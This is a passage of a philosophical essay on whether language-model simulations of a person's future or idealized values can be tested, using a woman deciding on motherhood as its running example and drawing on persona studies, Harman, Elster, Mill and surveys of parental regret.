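All these studies assume that a simulated person begins with the right values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, checked this for 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had its respondent's age, country, work, religion and similar details, and a position on two broad dimensions that the researchers derived from the respondent's survey answers. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

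The personas then discussed subjects such as the retirement age and remote work in about 4,000 conversations, which usually lasted around 15 turns. After each one, the system stored a summary of what the persona had argued and whether its position had changed, so that later conversations could build on earlier ones. The models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B played the personas.

About half of the personas failed to express their assigned values within the first two conversations, and only 2% to 7% drifted over the rest. The low drift doesn't show that the personas are accurate, even though measured values in adults are also fairly stable, because a persona can start with the wrong values and keep them. The study also didn't have the 1,200 respondents hold these conversations, so there is no way to know whether 2% to 7% is too little change, too much or about right.

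Some of the errors ran in a consistent direction. By the end, personas assigned middling values had tended to move towards the traditional and survival ends, and some combinations of values that are rare in the survey had become common. For some models, removing the demographic details made the personas more faithful to their assigned values. This may be because models given details such as "farm worker, rural, religious" replace the assigned values with a stereotype of that kind of person.

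The same substitution could affect the woman of 30. If her description includes her age, her town and the fact that she has just had a baby, the baby might outweigh everything she wrote about her love of novelty. The simulated mother would then be cautious because the model associates motherhood with caution, and part of the predicted change would be the difference between the woman and a stereotype. Giving the simulator her completed questionnaire may reduce the error but may not eliminate it, since Atif and colleagues had also stated the values outright. Before anyone uses such a simulator to predict what she will value after a birth, it should have to reproduce what she values now, on questions whose answers it was not given.

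## Whether a person's actual later values are the right target

So far, a simulator has counted as wrong whenever its prediction didn't match the answers a person later gave. That is the right standard for a forecast. But Railton, Lewis and Yudkowsky were interested in idealized values, the ones a person would have with error removed, and a simulation of those could be right even if it didn't match the later answers. However, someone could also use this argument to defend a bad simulator.

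### The case for matching

Suppose a simulator predicts that a 30-year-old woman would still put stimulation above security if she had a child and full information. She has the child, and at 35 she puts security first. The simulator's designer says this only shows how far she is from her ideal, fully informed self.

Her strong reply is that she now knows what it is like to look after her own child, which on Paul's account she could not have known at 30, however much she read. The designer can't call this knowledge irrelevant, because full-information accounts are meant to include it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for whom the desires that count are those of someone with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the outcome. If real mothers keep reacting to motherhood in ways that simulated mothers do not,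 the most likely explanation is that the simulator's forecast is bad.

The other argument is about evidence. Suppose one simulator predicts that fully informed mothers put security first, and another predicts that they put stimulation first. If no mother's later answers could count against either prediction, we couldn't tell a good idealization from a designer's opinion about how mothers ought to feel. We would also have no grounds for rejecting the method in Yudkowsky's example, where someone decodes the waving leaves of a potted plant as Fred's wishes.

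The mother's answers have more authority under the argument from experience than under the argument from evidence, because a source can be useful while being wrong in known ways, like a clock that runs five minutes fast. Someone who accepts only the argument from evidence can allow simulated values to differ from actual later values if there is an independent reason to expect the difference.

### Where an ideal answer should differ

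At 31 the woman has slept badly for eight months and rates novelty near the bottom of the scale. Idealization should remove the effect of fatigue on her judgment, since tired people often judge badly. But it should keep the broken sleep in the life she is judging, because a simulation without it would describe motherhood as few people experience it. Railton's A+ makes this distinction, because he thinks clearly but gives advice for A's real circumstances. A clear-headed adviser who took full account of the broken nights might still want her to keep some room for novelty, even if she has stopped wanting any.

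Poverty and pressure raise the same question. If she loses her job after the birth and moves into a damp flat, she may put security first because she has none. If she lives with parents-in-law who expect a mother to be traditional, she may rate tradition highly to keep the peace, and after a few years she may come to value it sincerely. A simulation of her as a mother with a decent income and no such pressure should give different answers. But if she is likely to be poor, a simulation that leaves out poverty is a bad guide to the life she is choosing.

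These gaps can make a perfect idealization look worse than a spreadsheet. In the constructed example earlier, where the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, someone who knew every woman's true later value would have a mean squared error of 0.128, and a simple regression would have 0.326. Suppose a simulator gives every woman's idealized value exactly, and that these values differ from the true later ones by *d* points. Its error is

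0.128 + *d*²

so it does worse than the regression once *d* exceeds about 0.44 points, a little over half a standard deviation. A matching test would then reject the simulator for being right.

A designer who blames the mismatch on exhaustion still needs evidence for that explanation. If exhaustion added 0.4 points to the woman's security score, the score should fall when the child starts sleeping through the night, and mothers with help at night should show a smaller rise. If neither happens, fatigue was not the reason for the mismatch. Many corrections of this kind can be checked against real people who live in slightly better conditions, so the simulator can still be tested.

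Correcting for the way a value came about is harder. A frightening birth might leave the woman so anxious that she will not let anyone else hold the baby, and this psychological injury would raise her security score. She might join a closed religious group that cuts her off from her old friends and teaches her that ambition is a sin. She might start gambling on her phone during night feeds and come to care about little else. Or, having given up a career she loved, she might decide that it never mattered much, because otherwise she would have to think she had made a terrible mistake. In each case she could answer the questionnaire sincerely, and a simulator that reproduced her answers would be accurate, but few people would call the result her idealized values.

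These examples are easy because the descriptions already include a verdict. The group's members would say that she had found God, and the mother who gave up her career might have learned that work was less important than she had thought. A neutral test would help, and one possible test is whether the process would have worked equally well with different content. A group that could have made its members believe anything is a poor source of values. But a mother would also have loved whichever child she had, and nobody thinks that discredits her love, so the test may raise suspicion but can't settle the matter alone.

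Chance also affects what the woman comes to value. She might have a baby who sleeps and be back at work within a year, still eager for novelty, or she might have a child with a serious heart condition and think about safety all day. A forecast can account for this by giving a range of outcomes, as described earlier. An idealization that took account of all these lives might instead settle on a view that none of the possible mothers would hold, because each of them knows only one life. Even if that view were right, it would not match her later answers in any of those lives.

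A woman who decides not to have children might value self-direction most at 45 and know her life as thoroughly as any mother knows hers. If the right target is whatever she values later, that target depends on her decision, so it cannot help her make it.

### Being glad afterwards

Most mothers are glad they had their children. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines whether this gives a woman a reason to have a child. She starts with an unproblematic case, a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. She then applies the same reasoning to a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving. The girl can correctly predict that if she has a child now, she will love him and will not wish she had waited, yet few people would conclude that she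 should conceive at 14.

In Harman's other main case, a couple's deaf baby could have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. The couple have deaf friends who are glad that nobody cured them as babies. If the couple refuse the implant, their son will grow up with a character shaped by deafness, and they will love him as he is and be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway.

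Harman denies that love has warped the parents' later judgement. Parents can accept that things would have gone better with the implant and still reasonably prefer the son they have to the very different person he would have been. She thinks the mistake is to apply this preference to a time before the attachment existed. The bad reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be in no worse position to know or to evaluate, she should prefer it now.

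A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If I know that tomorrow I will have good grounds to believe that the bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today. We want our beliefs to be true, and the truth about the bridge stays the same overnight. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we come to love different people. The girl's child does not exist yet, so she cannot yet love him in the way that would make it reasonable to prefer his existence.

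A childless woman who adopts a simulated mother's preferences as her own assumes something close to Reflection for Desires. If Harman is right, she may have no reason to share those preferences today, even if the simulator is accurate and the mother is a sound judge.

Later gladness also doesn't show which option is better, because if the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman gives the example of a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If the mother has the child, she will be intensely glad, because love is a stronger feeling than prudence. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, even though not having the child is the better choice.

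The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested a simpler diagnosis to Harman, that a preference that will exist only if you make a choice cannot justify that choice. Harman answers that this would miss some cases. A person might be bound to prefer later not to have done something, whether or not she does it, even though doing it is right. A reasonable aversion would play the part that love plays in the other examples. But Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist, so her answer is conditional. Both diagnoses lead to the same conclusion about the woman of 30.

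Philip Pettit raised a more serious worry, that Harman has refuted the principle only where love is involved. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too quick, because a rule can fail where attachment interferes and still hold elsewhere. Harman herself says that expecting to be glad is usually good evidence, unless something defeats it. Her defeaters include misleading evidence, unreasonable gladness, love for someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, likewise thinks that our future reasons sometimes have authority when we deliberate now.

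Pettit's worry makes little difference to parenthood, where love is the central change, but it matters for joining the military. Harman imagines considering the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and does not mind being lazy, but she expects that joining would make her tough and respectful, and that she would value both traits. In Schwartz's terms, conformity would rise and self-direction would fall. Harman says the argument for joining has the same flaw as the others, though she admits this is less obvious. Her best explanation is the last defeater on the list, that the soldier approves of discipline partly because she can no longer see herself as the person who lacked it.

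Harman's argument counts less against relying on a mother's value priorities than against relying on her gladness about a past choice. The mother cares about security largely because she now has a child to keep safe. That gives the woman of 30 no reason to care more about security yet, but it does give her a reason to prepare for caring more about it later, for example by keeping some savings.

### When values adapt

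Harman admits that her verdict on the implant is controversial. She bases it on the view that deafness limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture does not make up for. Many deaf adults reject that view and say they value their lives as they are. A common response is that they have merely adapted. Someone could respond the same way whenever a simulator's prediction conflicts with people's later reports, so that response needs as much scrutiny as the reports do.

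The philosopher Jon Elster gave the idea its standard form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when a person's options shrink and her wants shrink to fit them without her noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning by experience. One sign of the difference is what happens when the option returns. The fox will probably want the grapes again if someone lowers the branch, whereas a person who has tried both options still remembers what they were like.

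The best-known evidence comes from illness and disability. In 1999, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 people with disabilities. About 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because outsiders expect such lives to be bad. Those who rated their lives lower often spoke of pain, fatigue and loss of control over their bodies. Their lower ratings are evidence against the idea that adaptation makes everyone content whatever happens to them.

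These disagreements affect how treatments are valued. Health economists compare the benefits of treatments by rating states of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public rated life on home dialysis at 0.39 and patients rated it at 0.56. Replacing a year on dialysis with a year of full health is therefore a gain of 0.61 by the public's rating but only 0.44 by the patients', so using the patients' rating makes a cure look less valuable.

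Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson discussed the gap between patients' and the public's ratings of health conditions in *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003). The gap has several possible causes, and whose ratings to prefer depends on the cause.

| Possible cause of the gap | What it suggests about whose rating to use |
|---|---|
| Healthy people picture the illness and forget the rest of the patient's day | The patients' |
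| Healthy people do not foresee how well they would cope | The patients', unless coping meant giving up things that matter |
| Patients compare themselves with other patients | Neither as it stands, because the two groups use the scale differently |
| The description misleads healthy people about how severe the condition is | The public's, after a better description |
| Patients have stopped wanting what the illness rules out | Unclear |

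Only the last row resembles Elster's fox, and even there we can't tell from the label alone whether the comparison holds. A runner who loses the use of her legs and takes up chess may have settled for less, or she may have found something she likes as much. To tell which, we would need to know how she came to like chess and whether she has an accurate view of what she lost.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that critics of disabled people's testimony usually assume that disability makes a life worse, then conclude that anyone who says otherwise must have adapted. That conclusion cannot support the assumption, because it depends on it. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss the testimony of gay people or women who are content with who they are in a society that treats them badly. As Harman notes, Barnes rejected the sour-grapes reading of deaf people's preferences in a 2009 paper,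 and she developed her defence of disabled people's testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016).

Harman agrees that deaf people's preferences are not misguided, but denies that they show that deafness is as good as hearing. Her position is partly compatible with Barnes's, because a person's testimony can be good evidence about her own life but not enough to compare it with a life she has not led.

Some people may still adapt in the way Elster described, but Barnes's argument shows that the charge needs evidence about the process, not just dislike of the result. If the mother insists that her friends who travel are all secretly miserable, and they are not, she is misdescribing what she gave up, as the fox did. If her parents take the child for a month and her old appetite for novelty returns at once, the change may have been a response to lack of opportunity. If she instead misses the child and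 comes home early, that explanation is weaker. A researcher can test a simulated mother in the same way, by restoring an option and asking again, but the result is only as good as the simulator.

The charge also applies to the present values of the woman of 30. She has free weekends, a salary and no one who depends on her, and these circumstances probably helped make her fond of novelty. If fitting one's values to one's life discredits them, it discredits her present values as much as the mother's.

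### Whether anyone could judge from outside

Idealization could solve this problem if a single observer could know all these lives and compare them fairly. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. His argument concerns how the observer could learn what each life is like. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, sets it out step by step. For example, an ideal version of the woman of 30 would have to compare motherhood with childlessness.

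1. She could read reports of both lives. Then she would be like Mary in the black-and-white room, lacking the knowledge that only experience gives.
2. She could live through the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she would live the later ones differently. Sobel's example is a first kiss: someone who remembers many kisses cannot find out what it would be like to be kissed for the first time. Likewise, a woman who remembers raising three children cannot live a childless life as someone who never had any.
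3. She could lose her memory before each new life. Then each life would be authentic, but her judgement at the end of one might contradict her judgement at the end of another, and something would still have to decide between them.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a related problem. The traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A person who could appreciate every life might be so unlike the woman that it would be unclear why that person's opinion should count. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's similar remark that the limits idealization removes help shape how we value things. The woman cares about the choice partly because she has one life and limited years in which to have a child. An observer with unlimited lives might find it hard to see why the choice mattered.

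Defenders have several replies. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern describes, doubts that evaluating a life requires knowing what it is like, so an observer with enough ordinary facts could judge it without living it. This helps a simulator that works from text, but it requires rejecting Paul's starting point. In his thesis, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. That seems reasonable for easy pairs. One reader of Gwern's post compares a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by baboons, and people can rank those two days without an ideal observer. People agonise over motherhood and childlessness because the two are much closer.

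Gwern's own reply is that Sobel assumes the observer must never err, and that no method of judging could meet this demand. If we allow errors, all the versions of the observer become usable. This reply works for someone building a practical tool, but less well for Railton's theory, on which the observer's verdict is what makes something good for the person. An observer can err only if there is a right answer apart from her verdict, and the theory was meant to do without one.

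*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) raises a general challenge to correcting a person's desires to determine what is good for her. We replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a good battery helps the watch track it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Enoch therefore asks why we should correct a person's desires if those desires are what make things good for her. If we correct them because the corrected desires better track what is good for her, then something other than her desires makes it good.

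Sobel defended idealization against this objection in 2009, although he had attacked full-information accounts in 1994. He argued that the correction gives the person an accurate picture of the options. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should rinse her mouth between flavours, be equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions make sense before anyone knows the answer, and they do not assume that some flavour is objectively best. They only ensure that she responds to the flavour and not to leftover toothpaste. In the same way, a desire that would vanish once she knew what the thing was like was never quite a desire for that thing. Enoch replied with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

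Sobel's defence supports correcting a woman's mistaken picture of motherhood, but it does not obviously support making her more consistent, or closer to the person she would like to be, which is one of Yudkowsky's conditions. It also works best for experiences that leave a person unchanged. Sobel's earlier argument about the first kiss implies that a woman who has raised a child cannot undo its effects on her before trying another option. Sobel also accepts that a perfect forecast of every option may be impossible.

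The defence is still useful for testing. If idealization is meant to give an accurate picture of what a life would be like, real people's reports can show that the picture is wrong. If mothers report that the first year was lonelier than the simulated mother expected, her idealized verdict rests on a mistake, however carefully she reasoned afterwards. Mothers' actual later values are less direct evidence, but if the simulator gets them wrong for most women, and no explanation such as fatigue has been confirmed, its picture is probably wrong too.

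Even if the ideal version of the woman knew everything about both lives, she might still be torn between the safety and closeness of one and the freedom of the other. More facts would not tell her how to weigh these. Someone has to choose a procedure for settling the conflict, such as long reflection or a vote among copies of her with different experiences. If the woman chooses it at 30, her present blind spots affect the result. Letting the ideal version choose it would be circular, and many procedures would produce a version of her who approves of them. For example, a closed religious group could turn her into someone who thinks that joining the group was the ideal way to find the truth.

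The order of her experiences may also matter. A simulated woman who first lives as a mother and then travels for ten years might rank her values differently from one who does the same things in reverse. The rankings might converge after enough reflection, but nobody has shown that they would. And if she reflects for a thousand years, she may become someone whose reasons the woman of 30 cannot follow. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that tying a person's good to her own motivations is appealing partly because it gives her a reason to take an interest in that good. The woman of 30 might reasonably ignore advice from a simulated self so different from her.

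### What a simulation could be right about

Even if the woman has no single set of idealized values, a simulation can still be right about narrower questions, such as how mothers like her come to rank their values, which a matching test measures. It can also be right about how that ranking would differ with more sleep, more money or less pressure, which researchers can check against mothers who have those things.

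It might also find conclusions that hold across many reasonable ways of idealizing her. In an invented example, a researcher runs 40 simulations that vary the order of experiences, the length of reflection and the procedure for settling conflicts. The simulated person ends up ranking benevolence above power in 38 of them and security above stimulation in 21. The researcher could reasonably tell her that the first ranking seems robust and that the second depends on how the simulation is run. Reporting "security" as her idealized value because it ranked higher in two more runs would hide that dependence, which is the most important result.

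Agreement between runs is weak evidence if one language model produced them all. The simulated people in the personality test described earlier probably changed too uniformly, and a model with a fixed stereotype of motherhood would give the same answer however the researcher varied the procedure. Using different models would help, though models trained on similar text may share the stereotype. The runs should also include lives in which she has no child. If every simulated mother favours motherhood and every simulated childless woman favours childlessness, the researcher has learned that people tend to side with the life they have, as Harman's examples suggest.

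A simulation can't determine how much weight the woman should give to the people she might become. She could sensibly listen to the simulated mother's advice about which flat to rent if she does have a child, since the mother would have to live in it. She could also listen to the mother's account of the early years, as far as real mothers' reports support it. But the mother's approval would help her very little in deciding whether to have the child, and so would the approval of the simulated woman who never had one.

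## Other standards for judging a change of values

The woman of 30 may still want to know whether putting security above stimulation would be an improvement or just a change. An accurate forecast of her later answers doesn't settle that, so she needs another way to compare the two outlooks. Three possible standards rely on other people's testimony or judgement. A fourth involves testing the simulator on real lives and then using it to simulate conditions in which nobody lives.

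### Judges who have lived both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to explain how one pleasure could be better than another without being greater in amount. His test is to ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. Mill also applies the test to whole ways of living, and lets the majority decide when the judges disagree. The judges must know both options equally well and be equally able to enjoy them. A fool's preference for his own life over that of Socrates doesn't count, because he knows only his own.

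Mothers seem to qualify as judges under Mill's test, since all of them once had no children, but the woman's childless aunt does not. A researcher would need to ask mothers anonymously which life they prefer, because a mother may feel obliged to say that she prefers life with her child. They would also need evidence that each mother remembers her earlier life well and could still enjoy it. Polls suggest that most parents would choose parenthood again, so by Mill's test the woman should probably have a child.

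However, mothers know only part of the life she would be giving up. A woman who had her first child at 28 knows what it is like to be childless at 25, but not at 45 or 70. Women who became mothers at 43 know more of it, but they are unusual, and they don't know what having a child earlier would have been like. Mothers also have to rely on memory. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found in two panels of young adults that people tend to remember less change in themselves than their earlier answers show. A mother who remembers her younger self as much like her present one may therefore be rejecting a childless life different from the one she lived.

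Mill's condition about enjoyment causes more trouble. He denies that people who begin as idealists and sink into idleness are competent judges who chose the lower pleasures. He thinks they had already lost the ability to enjoy anything else, because the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant". By the same reasoning, a mother who no longer enjoys travelling alone can't judge a life of solitary travel, and a woman who has never wanted to hold a baby can't judge motherhood. Applying the condition strictly may leave very few judges, but a researcher who applies it only to judges who give the unwelcome answer will confirm whatever they already believed. Mill gives no independent way to tell whether someone has lost a capacity or changed her mind.

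The test works better for experiences that people can reverse. Someone who emigrated at 30 and went home at 40 has lived in both countries as an adult, and may still have the tastes that suit each. But people who return are more likely to have disliked living abroad than people who stay there. Mill's question is also narrower than the woman's. He asks which way of life is more agreeable, leaving aside its moral attributes and its consequences. A mother could answer that the childless years were more pleasant and still think she was wrong, in those years, to care so little about security.

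### Whether people would choose it again

Later endorsement is a simpler standard, which requires only that people who have had an experience would choose it again. It is easy to measure, and several polls have asked parents whether they would have children again.

Piotrowski (2021), in *How many parents regret having children*, asked 1,175 Polish parents aged 18 to 40 to answer yes or no to whether they would become parents again if they could travel back in time. He repeated the question with 1,280 parents aged 18 to 30, as reported by Science Norway. He also describes earlier polls in the United States and Germany. IPOL (2026), a polling project at the University of Iowa, surveyed a national sample of 1,000 American adults, about two thirds of them parents. YouGov asked British parents about regret in two surveys.

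| Parents | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans over 45, Gallup | How many children they would have if they could do it again | 7% said none |
| Germans, 2016 | Whether they agreed that, choosing again today, they would not want children | 8% fully agreed, 11% rather agreed |
| Poles aged 18–40, Piotrowski | Whether they would become parents again, yes or no | 13.6% said no |
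| Poles aged 18–30, Piotrowski | The same | 10.7% said no |
| Americans, IPOL | Whether they would have more, the same number, fewer or no children | 6.0% said none |
| Britons, YouGov | Whether they would have children if they could do it all again | 4% said no |
| Britons, YouGov | Whether they regret having children | 8% said they currently do |

The two British results differ by a factor of two even though they come from the same pollster, so the other differences may be due as much to the questions as to the countries. Polish parents who wished they had stopped at one child had to answer yes or no, while American parents in the IPOL survey could answer "fewer". IPOL also found that 29.8% of parents would have more children, about five times the share who would have none.

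On this standard the woman should have a child, since in every poll a large majority would choose parenthood again. But nearly anyone who asked would get the same answer. Piotrowski found regret among 9.8% of married parents, 18.2% of those in informal relationships and 27.3% of single parents, so even among single parents almost three in four would do it again. The rates are more useful to her as estimates of risk, though rough ones, because a parent who regrets having a child may be more likely to end up single.

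The polls also cover only people who became parents, most of whom presumably wanted to, though some did not want parenthood for its own sake. Rutgers' *Family Planning and the Fear of Missing Out* reports that fear of missing out may be one of the main reasons regretful parents had children. A woman considering motherhood because all her friends are having children might learn more from those parents than from the majority of parents polled.

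"Would you choose it again?" is a better question than "Are you glad you have your child?", because Harman's argument about love undermines the second. DW reports that 95% of parents in the German poll said they loved their children, while 19% agreed at least partly that they would not want children if they could choose again. At least 14% must therefore have said both. DW also describes the sociologist Orna Donath's interviews with 23 mothers who would all decide against having children. Mamamia's *The thing many parents feel but are scared to say out loud* (2026) adds that much of parents' regret seems to be about circumstances, such as the choice of partner, and not necessarily about the child.

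Researchers can ask the same question of people who closed off the possibility of children. In a 1999 American study by Susan Hillis and colleagues, about 20% of women sterilised at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years, compared with about 6% of women sterilised later. Most of these women already had children, so the figures are weak evidence about remaining childless. Still, a woman's age when she decides seems to affect how likely she is to endorse the decision later.

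None of these surveys asked about values. A mother might wish she had never had a child and still think her present ranking of values is wiser than her earlier one, or she might be delighted with her child and miss the bolder person she used to be. To apply the standard to values, a researcher could show each mother the questionnaires she filled in before and after the birth and ask which ranking she thinks is better.

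### Why people endorse their own changes

Even the answer to that question may be biased. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to believe everyone has a fundamentally good "true self". They are therefore more likely to see a change for the better as that true self emerging, and a change for the worse as more superficial.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans. Participants read short stories about a person who had changed, for example by giving up or taking up drinking. They chose whether the change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average they credited the true self with 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones. In the story about a boss, though, more participants saw the true self in the change for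 the worse than in the change for the better.

Participants also differed in what they counted as a good change. In the second study, some characters moved towards liberal positions, such as from sexism to belief in equality, and others towards conservative ones, such as from atheism to religion. Participants rated how far each character's true self had emerged on a nine-point scale.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
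|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The original study had found a much weaker political effect. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, reports a broader tendency for people to see the true self as good. It appeared in several cultures, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

If people judge their own changes in the same way, a mother who has come to care more about security and tradition will tend to feel that she has become who she really was, because she will be judging the change by her new values. Participants in the experiments judged strangers, so this is an inference. But people seem to expect their own changes to be improvements. Participants in the panels of Molouki and colleagues rated the ten Schwartz values, among other things, and forecast their later ratings. On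 average across all the measures, they predicted more improvement than took place. The panels lasted only four months and a year, but they come closer to testing forecast values than HorizonBench did.

### Whether the change corrected an error

The philosopher Charles Taylor suggested comparing two outlooks by examining the move from one to the other, which he called reasoning in transitions. One outlook is better than another if the move to it corrects an error, such as a confusion or a failure to notice something important, and the move back would not. This comparison doesn't require showing that the better outlook is right in any absolute sense.

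Suppose the woman ranks security low at 30 partly because she believes that people who settle down are always bored. She has a child, finds that she isn't bored, and ranks security higher. Her later outlook is better on this point because it corrects a false belief, and a mother who moved the other way by acquiring that belief would be making a mistake. Suppose instead that she ranks security higher because she now has a toddler who could fall down the stairs. She made no mistake at 30, when she had no toddler, and she won't be making one at 55 if she ranks novelty first again. In that case neither ranking is better by this standard, and much of the change that follows a birth is probably of this kind.

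To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to record the beliefs behind the woman's ratings at the first wave, as well as the ratings themselves, and find out at the second which beliefs she has dropped and whether they were false. Asking her later what she used to believe would not be enough, because people remember their old opinions poorly. A simulator could also be tested on which beliefs it predicts would change, and it would do badly if it predicted the right ratings for the wrong reasons.

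The method works well for factual errors and much less well when the alleged error is a matter of values. A woman who joins a strict religious group may say that she used to be blind to what matters, and a woman who leaves the same group may say the same. Calling one of them right requires a view about religion that doesn't come from their accounts. Parenthood adds a practical problem, because mothers can't return to being women who have never had a child. Women who firmly intended to have children and later decided against it are a partial substitute, but they have only imagined being mothers.

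Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman turned a similar idea into a survey method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to align AI systems with something other than their operators' instructions. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and summarises each person's answer as a "values card". Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one card's value to another's would have become wiser. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each record contains a situation and two cards, the second of which participants considered wiser.

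They tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts beforehand. This is close to Mill's test, except that other participants pick out the competent judges by finding their values persuasive.

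For the woman, the situation might be "deciding at 30 whether to have a child", with one card about staying open to new places and another about making a home someone can rely on. If most participants judged the second wiser, the graph would point towards the mother's outlook. A graph that also recorded the opposite judgements would show how one-sided opinion was, which is roughly the asymmetry Taylor looks for.

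But participants judge a description of a change that many of them will never have made. Their judgement may depend on how well the story is told, and a language model can write a moving account of a change in either direction. A researcher could check for this by having the model write one story about a woman who comes to value a home and another about a woman who comes to value freedom, then showing each to different people. If most readers call both women wiser, their answers reflect the storytelling. The bias towards seeing good changes as a person's true self could also affect these judgements, since liberals and conservatives would probably disagree about who had become wiser. Participants' satisfaction with the process is not evidence that their judgements are free of this bias.

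Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman have since argued, with a larger group of researchers, that institutions as well as AI systems should work from richer descriptions of people's values than preferences or votes provide. This extends the uses of the method but doesn't supply the missing comparison with people who have lived through the changes.

### Checking the simulator, then changing the conditions

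The remaining proposal uses real people's later values as evidence about the simulator without treating them as the goal. It has two steps:

1. The researcher tests the simulator on real women in ordinary conditions, as described earlier, and keeps it only if it beats the baselines.
2. The researcher then changes the conditions in the simulator's input. The simulated mother now sleeps well, has enough money, feels no pressure from relatives, knows both lives vividly and has had years to reflect. Her answers count as an estimate of the woman's idealized values.

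This seems reasonable, because we often trust a model in a new case after it has done well in old ones. But accuracy in the first step carries over to the second only if four things are true. Conditions such as sleep and money must affect values in the same way when they are ideal as when they are ordinary. These conditions must not interact in ways that the ordinary cases never revealed. The questions must mean the same to the idealized woman as to the mothers in the test. And the simulator must have predicted the ordinary mothers correctly because it captured these effects, not because it had learned what mothers usually say.

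The last requirement is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that mothers' security scores rise by 0.1 points for every hour of sleep they lose each night. Simulator A has learned this relationship, while Simulator B predicts a rise of 0.2 for every mother, however much she sleeps. If all the mothers in the test lose two hours, the simulators make the same predictions and get the same test score. For a mother who loses no sleep, however, A predicts no rise and B still predicts 0.2.

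A more varied sample helps only a little. If a third of the mothers lose one hour of sleep, a third lose two and a third lose three, B is wrong by 0.1 for two thirds of them, which adds about 0.007 to its mean squared error. As with the reluctant mothers earlier, the mistake would barely change the overall score, so the researcher has to test directly whether the simulator's errors depend on sleep.

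Even simulator A is less reliable when it describes the rested mother, because it has to extrapolate, or predict outside the range of the data. Every woman in the sample lost at least an hour of sleep. If a researcher fitted a straight line to the scores of 400 mothers, the standard error of the estimated average rise would be about 0.03 at two hours of lost sleep and about 0.08 at zero hours. The second figure also assumes that the line stays straight below one hour.

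Piotrowski's survey shows how extrapolating a trend can fail. In the survey, 21.4% of parents in a bad financial situation regretted having children, compared with 12.2% of those with minor financial problems. If a further step up in comfort brought the same drop, about 3% of parents with no financial problems would have regretted it, but 13.7% did. The gap between 3% and 13.7% is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. Money troubles seem to be linked to regret only when they are serious.

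The simulated woman also has all the ideal conditions at once, which makes her even less like anyone in the data. If four good conditions each occurred independently in one mother in ten, only one in 10,000 would have all four. In reality, good conditions tend to occur together, so there would be more such mothers, but a panel of 400 might still contain hardly any. Some conditions have no cases at all, since nobody has vivid knowledge of both lives or has reflected on them for a century.

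Researchers can still test how well a simulator predicts values as conditions improve. They can fit a statistical model to mothers with little money or help and have it predict the values of those with the most. A language model's training data covers both kinds of mother, so researchers can't withhold one group from it, but they can report its errors separately for mothers in poor, average and very good conditions. If the errors grow as conditions improve, the predictions for ideal conditions are probably worse still.

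Better-off mothers differ from others in more than their circumstances, so experiments would be stronger evidence. In the American trial Baby's First Years, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 low-income mothers to receive either $333 or $20 a month after giving birth. If a trial like this included a values questionnaire, a simulator could predict the difference in values between the two groups before anyone saw the results. Trials of home visits or help at night could test other kinds of support in the same way.

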